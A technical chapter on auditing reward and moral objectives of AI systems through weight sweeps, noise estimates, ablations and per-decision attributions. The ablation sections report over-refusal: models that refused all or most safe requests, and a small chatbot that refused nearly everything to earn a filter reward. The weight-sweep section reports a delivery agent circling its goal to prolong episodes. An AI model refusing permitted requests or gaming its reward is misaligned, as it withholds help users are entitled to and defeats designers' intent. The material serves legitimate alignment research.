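People often use weighted sums to choose between job candidates, suppliers or computer systems too, and the field of multi-criteria decision analysis studies such choices. Triantaphyllou and Sánchez (1997), in *A sensitivity analysis approach for some deterministic multi-criteria decision-making methods*, set out a way to test them by changing one weight or one score at a time and finding the point at which two options swap places in the ranking. A weight's stability interval is the range over which the best option stays best. For the chatbot's rule weight, the interval runs from 0.23 to just below 1.

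The most critical criterion is the one whose weight needs the smallest change to reverse a ranking, and it may not be the one with the largest weight. *Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, a survey of the field by Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998), includes an example in which the leading option totals 22.0 and the runner-up 21.5. The last column below shows the value at which each weight would make those two options tie if the other weights stayed the same.

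| Criterion | Weight | Leader's score | Runner-up's score | Weight at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 10 | 25 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 30 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 20 | 15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 30 | 30 | none |

Criterion 3 has the largest weight, but its weight would have to fall by 0.10 to produce a tie. Criterion 1 has half that weight, and an increase of 0.033 is enough. Criterion 4 has the second-largest weight and cannot affect the comparison at all, because both options score 30 on it. (The new weights no longer add up to one, but rescaling them all by the same factor leaves the ranking as it is.)

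Testing one weight at a time can also make a ranking look more stable than it is. The leader stays ahead if the weight of criterion 2 is cut to 0.12 or the weight of criterion 3 is cut to 0.35, but making both cuts reverses the order. A moral objective with several rules has the same problem, so an auditor should try changing at least some of the weights together.

A designer should test the scores the same way as the weights, because a wide stability interval doesn't show how sensitive the choice is to errors in the scores. At weights of 0.5 each, the polite refusal would beat the gentle truth if the learned model had rated the refusal just over 0.05 higher. A small error in the learned score could therefore change the chatbot's choice, even though the choice holds across a wide range of rule weights.

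### Compromises that no weighting selects

Suppose that actions can follow a rule to different degrees, and that each action is scored from 0 to 1 for compliance and for learned acceptability. A strict action scores (1, 0), a lenient one (0, 1) and a compromise (0.4, 0.4). If compliance has weight w and acceptability has weight 1 − w, the totals are w for the strict action, 1 − w for the lenient one and 0.4 for the compromise. The system chooses the action with the highest total, so it never chooses the compromise, because w and 1 − w cannot both be below 0.5. It chooses the lenient action at w = 0.49 and the strict one at w = 0.51.

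Neither extreme beats the compromise on both scores, so all three actions are on the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option matches or beats on every score. On a graph, the compromise lies below the straight line between the two extremes, which passes through (0.5, 0.5). A compromise at (0.6, 0.6) would lie above the line and win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. Das and Dennis (1997) explain in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* that a weighted sum can reach every part of the front only if the front has no inward dents.

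They also explain why evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced results even without dents, as in the bell-curve example above. *SURF* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the weights so that the results spread evenly along the front. An auditor can more simply add new weights between any two neighbouring settings that give very different behaviour. If the difference remains no matter how close the two weights are, no weighting selects any behaviour in between.

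The auditor can then look for skipped compromises by scoring the same logged options with a different formula. One alternative picks the option with the smallest maximum weighted shortfall from an ideal. If the ideal is a score of 1 on both counts, the compromise falls short by 0.6 on each, while each extreme falls short by 1 on one of them. The compromise now wins for any w between 0.375 and 0.625. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) compares weighted sums with such alternatives, partly on whether they can reach the compromises that weighted sums skip.

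Training complicates this because a trained model can choose at random. A model that took the strict action half the time and the lenient action otherwise would average 0.5 on both scores, which is better than the compromise. But a chatbot that lies to half its distressed users and is brutally honest with the rest gives none of them a compromise. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that fixed weights are a serious limitation in training language models, and its method changes the weights during training. A system trained this way has a schedule or procedure for setting the weights, rather than a single nominal weight to audit.

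### When more weight made the result worse

The clearest recent test of retraining at different weights does not involve moral objectives. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained two language models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (14 billion), to turn written descriptions of business processes into flow diagrams.

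Software rated each valid diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax (following the notation's rules), readability (avoiding needless complexity) and faithfulness (matching a reference diagram). The reward was a weighted sum of the three scores, or −1 for an invalid diagram. Rombach and colleagues compared equal weights with versions that gave one score 60 per cent of the weight and the others 20 per cent each, and tested the resulting models on 105 new descriptions. The table covers the models that had first learned from example diagrams. Each row gives one quality's score under equal weights and when that quality had 60 per cent of the weight.

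| Quality | Llama, equal weights | Llama, 60% | Qwen, equal weights | Qwen, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.926 | 0.662 | 0.888 | 0.881 |
| Readability | 0.934 | 0.813 | 0.923 | 0.946 |
| Faithfulness | 0.594 | 0.564 | 0.567 | 0.548 |

Giving a quality extra weight improved that quality in only one of six cases. For Llama, it made all three qualities worse. Qwen's readability rose slightly whichever quality had the extra weight, and it rose most, to 0.962, when that quality was faithfulness. Rombach and colleagues suggest that readability is the easiest score to raise, since a model can always draw a simpler diagram. If so, Qwen's effective priorities depended more on what was easy to learn than on the stated emphasis.

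Llama's syntax score fell when it was trained on the formula that favours syntax. A model's average reward under any weighting is the weighted sum of its average scores, so both Llama models can be compared under that formula. On valid diagrams, the model trained with equal weights averages 0.861, while the model trained to favour syntax averages only 0.684. The second model also produced fewer valid diagrams, 82 against 102. Training therefore failed to optimise the reward. The drop in syntax shows how far a trained model can end up from what its reward favours, but reveals little about how the formula trades syntax against the other qualities.

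Rombach and colleagues offer two explanations. First, their training method generates four diagrams for each description and compares them. If most of the weight is on syntax and the four hardly differ in syntax, the comparison gives the model little useful information. Second, the three qualities depend on the same diagram, so changes aimed at one can damage the others. They did not test either explanation separately.

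Another, simpler possible explanation is chance. The study included two versions of the equal-weight reward that were mathematically identical but ran through separate code. Llama's syntax scores under these versions were 0.926 and 0.869, and the lower score was almost the same as that of the run that put 60 per cent on syntax. When training started from the original Llama model, without the example diagrams, the two equal-weight runs scored 0.664 and 0.839, and the syntax-weighted run fell between them at 0.769.

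The drop from 0.926 to 0.662 was highly statistically significant, but the tests compared only two trained models across many descriptions. A second pair trained the same way might not differ as much. The study also tested only one unequal ratio, 3:1:1, so the effect of a milder emphasis is unknown.

### The weight that guarantees ethical behaviour

A designer may want to know how large a weight has to be before an agent always puts ethics first. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, calculated this for a simulated delivery robot. The robot carries a package across a small grid with a river and a bridge. It should not push people off the bridge, and it should rescue anyone who falls into the water. Dargasz's main interest was an agent that derives its obligations from explicit reasons. The weight belongs to a comparison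 agent, built with a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, that maximises

delivery reward + w_e × ethical reward.

The ethical reward is negative for pushing and positive for rescues. Both parts are hand-written, so this is a trade-off between ethics and the task, with no learned moral score. The method finds a switching weight for whole courses of action, the smallest w_e at which every optimal policy also earns the most ethical reward possible.

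The guarantee required a weight of 0.53, or 35 per cent of the total, when the robot always began from its normal starting position. When the guarantee had to cover every state the robot could be in, the required weight rose to 3.56, or 78 per cent. The higher figure came from a state in which the robot was about to deliver its package and had to turn back for a rescue.

An example with invented numbers shows why the state matters so much. Suppose that a delivery and a rescue are each worth 1 before weighting, that rewards lose 10 per cent of their value with each step of delay, and that delivery ends the episode, as it did in Dargasz's training. A robot 14 steps from its goal can deliver directly, or make a rescue after 7 steps and deliver after 16. The detour cuts the value of the delivery from 0.23 to 0.19 and adds a rescue worth 0.48 times w_e, so the rescue is worthwhile if w_e is above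 about 0.09. A robot about to deliver can collect 1 immediately, or make a rescue after 7 steps and deliver after 14, when the delivery is worth only 0.23. The rescue is then worthwhile only if w_e is above (1 − 0.23)/0.48, or about 1.6.

A designer who tested the robot only from its usual starting point could therefore choose a weight that looks safe but fails in the rare state where the incentive to act wrongly is greatest. The required weight also changed with the surroundings, rising from 1.95 to 2.2 when Dargasz had people fall into the water at a bridge instead of at the shore, and from 1.95 to 2.49 when a person blocking one bridge moved to the other.

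Trained with a weight of 3.45, the comparison agent made a rescue in all 874 test episodes in which someone fell into the water, pushed nobody and always delivered its package. It had also learned where the person would fall and went there in advance to wait. In another layout, an agent trained in the same way walked around its delivery point, probably because delivering would have ended the episode before it could make the rescue. A graph of violation rates would not show either of these behaviours, so an auditor should also watch some episodes at each weight.

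### Telling a weight effect from training noise

Two models trained with the same objective weights will differ, and an auditor has to know by how much before attributing a difference to the weights. The simplest check is to repeat the training with only the seed changed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training a model to reason in Greek, reports three such runs of one configuration. The differences between those runs were larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the study tested.

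The number of runs an auditor needs follows from a standard formula. Let σ be the standard deviation between repeated runs and Δ the effect the auditor wants to detect. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of runs at each weight is about

n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·(σ/Δ)², or roughly 16·(σ/Δ)².

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, measured σ at about 0.05. At that σ, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs at each weight, detecting 3 points takes 44, and detecting 2 points takes about 99. Sweeping 11 weights with 16 runs at each would take 176 training runs, which few auditors could afford for a large model.

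Results from fewer runs can mislead. *CRAX* (2026) measured how uncertainty changes with the number of runs in safe reinforcement learning, where agents pursue a task under safety limits. Averaged over its tasks, the uncertainty interval shrank from about 90 per cent with two runs to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. With three runs, the intervals for different methods overlapped too much to rank the methods clearly. On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about 30 per cent with ten runs.

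What the auditor varies between runs also matters. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) combined eight seeds with each of three independent draws of training data, in three settings. The seed accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance. Most of the rest came from the data draw and from unexplained differences between runs. Repeating runs on the same data could therefore make the results look more stable than they are.

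Noise also differs between measures. In all three runs of the Greek study, 100 per cent of the reasoning was in Greek and its average length was between 132 and 152 words, while other results varied a great deal. An auditor of a moral objective should estimate the noise separately for rule violations and for learned scores, because one may need far more runs than the other.

The formula assumes that results cluster around a single average. Llama's syntax scores may not, since some runs stayed above 0.8 and others collapsed to about 0.66. If they don't, it is more useful to estimate how often training collapses at each weight, which requires more than a handful of runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* describes a similar split between good and bad runs that became visible only with the tenth seed.

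With a limited budget, it makes sense to repeat training at the nominal weight several times first, then train at a few widely spaced weights and add more only where the results fall outside the range of the repeats. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) offers another way to reduce the number of training runs, using a small portfolio of trained models chosen to serve many weightings. An auditor could score every model in the portfolio at every weight without further training. But a model whose total score is close to the best can still break the rule much more often than the best model does, so the auditor would have to train new models near any weight where a violation matters.

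## What happens when the rule or the learned part is removed?

Setting a term's weight to zero is the extreme point of a sweep. Engineers call removing one component an ablation. They use ablations more often than full sweeps because an ablation needs only two results, one with the term and one without. But there are several ways to remove a term, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same system.

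### Four ways to remove a term

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods for explaining AI models all simulate removing an input. The methods differ in how they remove it, which behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the result. Removing a term from a moral objective involves the same three choices.

An auditor who can rerun the formula can remove a term by setting it to zero, replacing it with its average over the options, or shuffling its values among the options. If the developer used the blend for training, the auditor can also train a new model without the term. The table applies these removals to the chatbot from the first section, which can tell a comforting lie (A), tell a gentle truth (B) or politely refuse to discuss the matter (C). With both terms in place, it chooses B.

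| Removal | Question it answers | Without the rule | Without the learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the term to zero | Would the system choose differently if the formula lacked this term? | A wins | B and C tie |
| Replace it with its average | Would it choose differently if the term rated every option the same? | A wins | B and C tie |
| Shuffle its values | How much does the choice depend on each option having its own value? | A wins two thirds of the time, B one third | B and C each win half the time |
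| Retrain without the term | What does the term add to learning? | Needs a new model | Needs a new model |

So both terms matter, but for different comparisons.

In a plain sum, setting a term to zero and replacing it with its average always lead to the same choice, because both give the term the same value for every action. The choices can differ in other formulas, such as the earlier U = L·(1 − P), where a broken rule sets the total to zero. Setting L to zero makes all three actions tie, which suggests that the learned score decides everything. Replacing L with its average of 0.68 leaves B and C tied at 0.68 and the lie at zero, which shows that the rule still excludes the lie. The two methods can also lead to different results if the system refuses to act when the total is below a fixed threshold.

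When terms are correlated, the auditor has to decide which average to use. Covert and colleagues argue for averaging over cases that share the same values of the other inputs. In the moral objective, this would replace each lie's learned score with the average score of lies. If lies usually get low scores, part of the learned score's influence stays in the total. The result then measures what the score adds to the information in the rule, not what would happen if an engineer deleted the score.

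Shuffling a term's scores keeps their spread but breaks the link between each score and its option. This can do more damage than deleting the term, because a gentle, truthful option may receive the penalty meant for a lie. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) uses shuffling to define model reliance, which is a model's error after a variable is shuffled divided by its error before. If human reviewers reject 10 per cent of a system's choices, and 25 per cent after the auditor shuffles the learned scores, the system's reliance on those scores is 2.5. A value of 1 means that shuffling doesn't change the error.

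### Rule Based Rewards

OpenAI's study of Rule Based Rewards includes the removal of both parts. The learned score rates helpfulness, not morality, but the rules cover how a chatbot should respond to unsafe requests. For a response c to a prompt p, the total reward is

R_total(p, c) = R_learned(p, c) + w_1·φ_1(p, c) + … + w_N·φ_N(p, c).

Each φ is one of the rule features described earlier. The formula has between 18 and 23 of them, depending on whether the chatbot should comply, refuse briefly or refuse with sympathy. The learned score has a fixed weight of 1.

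To find the rule weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses of differing quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. They then chose the weights that minimised a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs in which response a should rank above response b:

max(0, 1 + R_total(p, b) − R_total(p, a)).

A pair contributes nothing to the loss once the better response leads by at least 1 point. If the learned score puts a harmful answer 2 points ahead of a refusal, the rules must favour the refusal by at least 3 points to bring the loss to zero. If the learned score already puts the refusal 1 point ahead, the rules need to add nothing. The fitted weights therefore reflect how much correction the learned score needs on these examples, not how much the designers care about each rule. A different learned score would lead to different weights.

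Mu and colleagues compared three main models: a helpful-only model trained without safety data, a human-data model trained with safety ratings from human annotators, and a rule-based model trained with the rules instead of those ratings. The first version of the human-data model refused every safe request in the evaluation, even though safety ratings made up only 1 per cent of the data behind its learned score. Those ratings included too few examples of unnecessary refusals, so the researchers added more and retrained the model.

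The removals used a medium-sized model, so the table gives the appendix results for that size. (The appendix appears to swap the headings for unsafe content and over-refusal. The table uses the order that fits the paper's main results.)

| Version | Responses free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
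| Human data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Rule-based | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Rule-based, no rule reward | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Rule-based, no learned score on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| Rule-based, no rule-derived examples | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% |

The human-data model was the safest but refused a quarter of the safe requests. A larger version of it would not discuss how to steal a base in baseball. The rule-based model was less safe but refused far fewer safe requests. Human evaluators found the same pattern in the largest models. The rule-based model avoided unsafe content 97.3 per cent of the time and refused 3.0 per cent of safe requests, while the human-data model always avoided unsafe content but refused 15.3 per cent of safe requests.

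Without the rule reward, the share of responses free of unsafe content fell by 5.3 points and the ideal refusal style disappeared. Without the learned score on safety prompts, that share fell by only 0.4 points, and the share of safe requests that the model did not refuse fell by 2.4 points. Both shares have standard errors of 1.0 to 1.5 points in these runs, so removing the learned score had no clear effect. The standard errors come from five snapshots near the end of training and do not include any variation between training runs.

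Removing the learned score appears to have changed little in these results, but Mu and colleagues removed it only on safety-relevant prompts. The model still learned from it on all other prompts, and what a model learns from ordinary requests can affect how it handles borderline ones.

Removing the rule reward also removed only part of the rules' influence. Before reinforcement learning, that model had trained on examples of ideal responses, which the researchers had selected with the help of the rules. In the last row of the table, a model that had the rule reward but not those examples reached 95.8 per cent on the first measure, 10.9 points above the helpful-only model. The rule reward added less, 5.3 points, when the model had already trained on the examples. Part of the larger gain may come from the safety prompts, which the helpful-only model never saw in training.

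Mu and colleagues also tested the reward directly, without training a model on it. On prompts that call for a refusal, the learned score alone did not separate perfect refusals from judgmental ones, or even from responses with forbidden content. With the rules added, the reward ranked the responses correctly. This helps explain why dropping the learned score on safety prompts worsened results so little.

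Removing a term compares its full strength with none, so it can miss what happens in between. In a further test, the researchers set the rule weights by hand and trained two models, one with weights ten times as large as the other's. With the smaller weights, 96.2 per cent of responses were free of unsafe content, but only 2.9 per cent of refusals had the ideal style. With the larger weights, the figures were 98.6 and 67.5 per cent. Fairly small weights were enough to prevent most unsafe content, but much larger ones were needed for most refusals to have the ideal style.

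### What developers did next

OpenAI later replaced the sum with a product. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which the company used for GPT-5. One model rates a response's helpfulness h from 0 to 1, another rates its safety s from 0 to 1, and the reward is h·s. A seriously unsafe response has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is.

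When the objective is a product, an auditor can remove a term by setting it to 1 or to its average. Setting it to zero would make every response earn zero. Yuan and colleagues found that their method made responses safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and left them about as safe as before on openly malicious ones. But their controlled experiment replaced the whole refusal-based training method, so it does not show what h and s each contributed.

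Other developers still add rewards together. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an equally weighted sum of four safety rewards to train models that reason before they answer. They then retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, leaving out three of the four rewards, one at a time. The first results column gives the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely. The second gives a combined score for safe answers and for reasoning that recognises the danger.

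| Version | Harmful requests | Answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All four rewards | 99.6% | 78.0 |
| No reward for harmless content | 78.2% | 46.1 |
| No reward for assessing safety in the reasoning | 93.7% | 52.1 |
| No reward for consistency between reasoning and answer | 92.8% | 47.9 |

Removing the reward for harmless content lowered the score on harmful requests over three times as much as removing either of the other two rewards. Removing any one of the three lowered the combined score by a similar amount, between 26 and 32 points. So although the rewards had equal weights, their importance differed greatly on the harmful requests and only slightly on the combined score.

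### The same removal on different models

Many companies run a chatbot together with a safety filter, a separate model that blocks responses it judges unsafe. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, propose a training method for such chatbots called Boundary Guidance. Its reward is

R = u + |t − 0.5|,

where u is a learned usefulness score and t is the filter's estimate of the probability that the response is unsafe. The filter blocks responses when t reaches 0.5 and makes most of its mistakes near that point. The second term therefore rewards responses that the filter can classify confidently, whether as safe or as unsafe. Both terms come from learned models, so this is not a test of a written rule, but the study does compare the full reward with each term alone.

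Each cell in the table gives helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, then harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 3. An AI judge rated the responses with the filter in place.

| Model | Before training | Both terms | Filter term only | Usefulness score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.26 / 0.17 | 1.40 / 0.01 | 2.38 / 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.75 / 0.04 | 2.75 / 0.03 | 2.76 / 0.03 |
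| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.66 / 0.04 | 2.67 / 0.01 | 2.65 / 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.71 / 0.03 | 2.80 / 0.05 | 2.79 / 0.05 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, either term alone worked as well as both together, which can happen when two terms teach the same behaviour. Without the usefulness score, the smallest model refused nearly everything, and its helpfulness on harmless requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Refusing is an easy way to get the filter reward, because the filter can classify a refusal as safe with high confidence. Training Gemma without the filter term made it slightly more harmful than before.

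Ball and Haupt trained each version only once, so some of the small differences may be due to chance. An auditor's conclusion about whether removing the usefulness score did harm would also depend on which AI model was the judge. When the 7-billion-parameter chatbot was trained with the filter term alone, its helpfulness rose by 0.03 according to the first judge but fell by 0.24 according to another.

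### How much does one term add?

The effect of removing a term also depends on which other terms are present. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, built a reward for writing and other open-ended tasks from three scores, each between 0 and 1. It is not a moral objective, but it combines strict rules with broader judgment. A language model marks each response against a checklist written for the prompt (s_r) and gives it an overall rating (s_g). Small programs check exact requirements such as a word limit (s_c). The reward is

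R = (s_r + s_c + α·s_g) / (2 + α).

Prompts with no exact requirements use the same formula without s_c. In the first experiment, α was 1, so all the scores had equal weight. Weng and colleagues tested how well different combinations of scores ranked good responses above bad ones, without training a model.

| Scores already in use | Result without code checks | Result with code checks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
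| Overall rating | 80.0 | 80.7 | 0.7 |
| Checklist | 77.0 | 77.8 | 0.8 |
| Checklist and overall rating | 84.7 | 85.1 | 0.4 |

The code checks add 0.4 points when both other scores are present and 0.7 or 0.8 points otherwise, probably because the other two scores together already catch some of the same mistakes.

The Shapley value gives a single figure by averaging over the orders in which someone could add the terms. The Shapley effects described earlier use the same idea to divide up variance, but it works for any measure of performance. Let v be the result with a given set of terms in use. For two terms, the Shapley value of term 1 is

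½·[v(1 alone) − v(neither)] + ½·[v(both) − v(2 alone)].

The first bracket is what term 1 adds when it comes first, and the second is what it adds when it comes last. To apply this to the code checks and the overall rating, keep the checklist in use throughout, so that "neither" means the checklist alone:

Code checks: ½·(77.8 − 77.0) + ½·(85.1 − 84.7) = ½·0.8 + ½·0.4 = 0.6.

Overall rating: ½·(84.7 − 77.0) + ½·(85.1 − 77.8) = ½·7.7 + ½·7.3 = 7.5.

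The two values add up to 8.1, exactly the improvement from 77.0 to 85.1. Removing each term separately from the full reward gives 0.4 and 7.3. This total of 7.7 leaves out the improvement that either term could have provided. Adding each term separately to the checklist gives 0.8 and 7.7, which add up to 8.5 because that improvement is counted twice.

Although the two scores have equal weights, the overall rating's Shapley value on this benchmark is more than twelve times that of the code checks. The ratio depends on the cases, since many prompts have no exact requirements to check. On the part of the benchmark that tests precise instructions, the Shapley values rise to about 4.0 for the code checks and about 12.7 for the overall rating. The ratio also depends on the quality of the judge. When Weng and colleagues used an older language model to produce the checklist marks and overall ratings,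 the values over the whole benchmark were 1.6 for the code checks and 4.3 for the overall rating.

The number of results needed to calculate Shapley values doubles with each added term, from four for two terms to 32 for five. This is manageable if the auditor only has to recompute scores, but if the system has to be retrained, each result takes a separate training run. The values are also averages over many cases, and dividing a single decision among the terms takes a different calculation.

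### A weak term or an inaccurate one?

If removing the learned part changes little, its weight may be too low, or the learned model may be rating actions badly. Raising the weight helps only in the first case. An early study of moral behaviour in text-based games separated the two explanations.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, labelled the immoral actions in 25 adventure games by reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' code. Their agent estimated how many points each action would eventually earn. The program subtracted 10 from the estimate for any action that a moral judge classified as immoral, which was enough to rule it out in practice. The researchers kept this penalty the same and changed the judge. Immorality in the table is the total severity of the agent's immoral actions in one playthrough.

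| Moral judge | Immorality | Share of the game's points earned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Model of how pleasant situations are | 2.44 | 3.96% |
| Model of everyday moral judgments | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Perfect oracle, using the researchers' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Removing the model of everyday morality raised immorality from 1.90 to 3.13. An oracle, meaning a perfect judge, prevented almost all immoral actions with the same penalty, so the penalty was already large enough. The learned judge achieved 41 per cent of the oracle's reduction because it was inaccurate, scoring only 63.4 per cent on a hard set of moral questions. Without the oracle comparison, a designer might wrongly conclude that the moral term has only a moderate influence and needs more weight.

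These agents made little progress in the games, and language models have improved greatly since 2021, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful, though. Auditors of real systems have no oracle, but they can ask people to rate a sample of options carefully, replace the learned scores with those ratings and recalculate the choices. If many choices change, errors in the learned model matter. Otherwise, the designer should look at the weights or the rules.

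Hendrycks and colleagues also used the oracle in training, subtracting 0.5 from the agent's reward for each immoral action. Immorality fell only to 1.26, compared with 0.13 when the same oracle's penalty was applied as the agent chose each action. An accurate term can therefore have a limited effect if the agent has to learn from it, although the two penalties also differed in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

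An inaccurate term can have a large influence on a system's decisions, and much of the effect of removing it would be an improvement. When Mu and colleagues estimated their rule features with language models of different sizes, the smallest judged individual statements correctly 44 per cent of the time and the largest 94 per cent. Chatbots trained with the different judges were about equally safe, but those trained with smaller judges refused more safe requests. Ball and Haupt saw something similar when they trained the 7-billion-parameter model with only the filter term, using a smaller filter. Harmfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.11, but helpfulness also fell, from 2.99 to 2.10.

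### Why retraining answers a different question

The auditor can retrain the model without one term of the reward and compare the result with the original. Because the finished models no longer use the reward, the comparison measures only how much that term contributed to learning, given everything else in the training, and not how the original model now weighs one consideration against another.

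Weng and colleagues ran both kinds of test and got very different results. When the reward only ranked existing responses, adding the overall rating to the checklist gained 7.7 points, and adding the code checks to both gained another 0.4. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each version of the reward and averaged each model's scores on three benchmarks. In training, the overall rating added 0.6 points and the code checks added 2.1.

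Two of those three benchmarks test how well a model follows precise instructions, which favours the code checks, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable between experiments. The training schedule also differed from the one in the ranking test. The weight of the overall rating fell steadily from 1 to 0 over about 800 steps. By the end, the rating no longer affected the updates, but it had already influenced what the model learned.

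A rule penalty can also lose its effect during training even if its weight never changes. Early on, some of a model's responses to a prompt break the rule and others do not, so the penalty affects their advantages. Once every response follows the rule, the penalty is always zero and has no effect on the update. Removing the penalty late in training might therefore cause no immediate change, while retraining without it from the beginning might lead to a lot of rule-breaking.

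The remaining terms can also make up for the missing one. Suppose a developer retrains the chatbot without its rule against lying. If the learned score is usually low for lies, the new model may learn to be almost as honest as the old one. The auditor would then find that removing the rule had little effect, even if the rule was the main reason the original model learned to be honest. The two models might still differ on comforting lies, where the rule and the learned score disagree, so the auditor should compare them on those cases separately.

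Some reward terms are essential for learning but are not priorities in the trained model's decisions. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) trains models to follow harmless instructions in outside material and reject harmful ones, using a reward with four parts. Removing the reward for following harmless instructions made the model refuse too much, and removing the reward for rejecting harmful ones made it comply too readily, which matches the purposes of those terms. But when the reward for correctly structured output was removed, the model's usefulness collapsed, while its rejection of harmful instructions stayed almost intact. This does not mean the original model prioritized structure over usefulness.

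Removing a term can improve the measured result. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), a study of scientific reasoning, trained a small language model with and without a reward for reasoning that matches the final answer. Without that reward, accuracy at detecting scientific claims rose from 84.75 to 99 per cent. The researchers kept the reward because it helps reduce logical errors that accuracy on this task does not measure. A moral rule could likewise appear to make a system worse if the auditor measured only how acceptable people found the answers.

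## Which part decided one particular action?

Ablations usually average over many cases, but someone investigating a single bad reply or accident needs to know what decided that case. If the system adds up its terms when it chooses, an auditor can find out by subtraction, but must first specify which alternative to compare the chosen action with.

### The answer depends on the alternative

The chatbot from the first section told a gentle truth (B). It could have told a comforting lie (A) or politely refused to discuss the matter (C). With both weights at 0.5, B's lead over each alternative splits as follows.

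| Comparison | Learned score | Rule | B's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | −0.15 | +0.50 | +0.35 |
| B over C | +0.025 | 0 | +0.025 |

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) draws on the psychologist Denis Hilton's point that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". "Why did the chatbot tell the truth?" can therefore mean why it didn't lie or why it didn't refuse. The rule is the reason it didn't lie, and the learned score is the reason it didn't refuse.

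People often don't name an alternative, so an explanation method needs a default one. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) use the agent's second-best action, which for the chatbot is the refusal. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), a study of ship navigation, compares the chosen route with two alternatives and, for each, names the criterion on which the chosen route is most improved. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) considers every valid alternative and lists any factor that matters in the comparison with at least one of them. For the chatbot, that list would include both terms.

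An audit that always compares the chosen action with the second-best one will tend to miss the effect of a rule that works. A strong penalty pushes forbidden options far down the ranking, so the second-best action usually follows the rule too, and the rule contributes nothing to the chosen action's lead. The auditor should therefore also compare the chosen action with the one that would have won without the term being tested, which for this rule is the comforting lie.

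Subtraction gives a clear answer only because the objective is a sum. The reward that OpenAI later adopted multiplies helpfulness h by safety s. Suppose an unsafe answer has h = 0.9 and s = 0, while a safe one has h = 0.6 and s = 1, so the safe answer leads by 0.6. If the auditor starts with the unsafe answer's scores and changes helpfulness first, the reward stays at zero, and safety accounts for the whole 0.6. If the auditor changes safety first, safety adds 0.9 and helpfulness subtracts 0.3. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving +0.75 for safety and −0.15 for helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues also use one helpfulness score for both direct answers and safe alternatives, so a split between h and s can't show which kind of help earned the reward.

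### Agents that plan ahead

When an agent makes a series of decisions, an action can matter mainly for what it leads to. Many reinforcement learning agents therefore learn a value function, Q(s, a). It estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. Normally this is a single number. In reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate value Q_k for each term of the reward, and

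Q(s, a) = w_1·Q_1(s, a) + … + w_K·Q_K(s, a).

The auditor can then subtract values the same way as scores. In the delivery robot example from the discussion of weight sweeps, which uses invented numbers, the robot is about to deliver its package. With a weight of 2 on the ethical reward, it turns back for the rescue.

| Option | Delivery value | Weighted ethical value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, then deliver | 0.23 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
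| Deliver at once | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Difference | −0.77 | +0.96 | +0.19 |

The split makes sense only if all the components are based on the same future. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed using such values to explain decisions, and found that the existing training method HRA breaks this condition. HRA trains each component as if the agent would go on to maximise that component alone. For the robot's first step towards the rescue, the delivery value would be 0.81, because a robot that maximised only delivery would turn round at once and deliver two steps late. The ethical value would still be 0.96, because a robot that maximised only the ethical component would carry on to the rescue. The robot can't do both, so the total of 1.77 would be too high; the correct total is 1.19. The detour would also appear to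 reduce the delivery value by 0.19 instead of 0.77.

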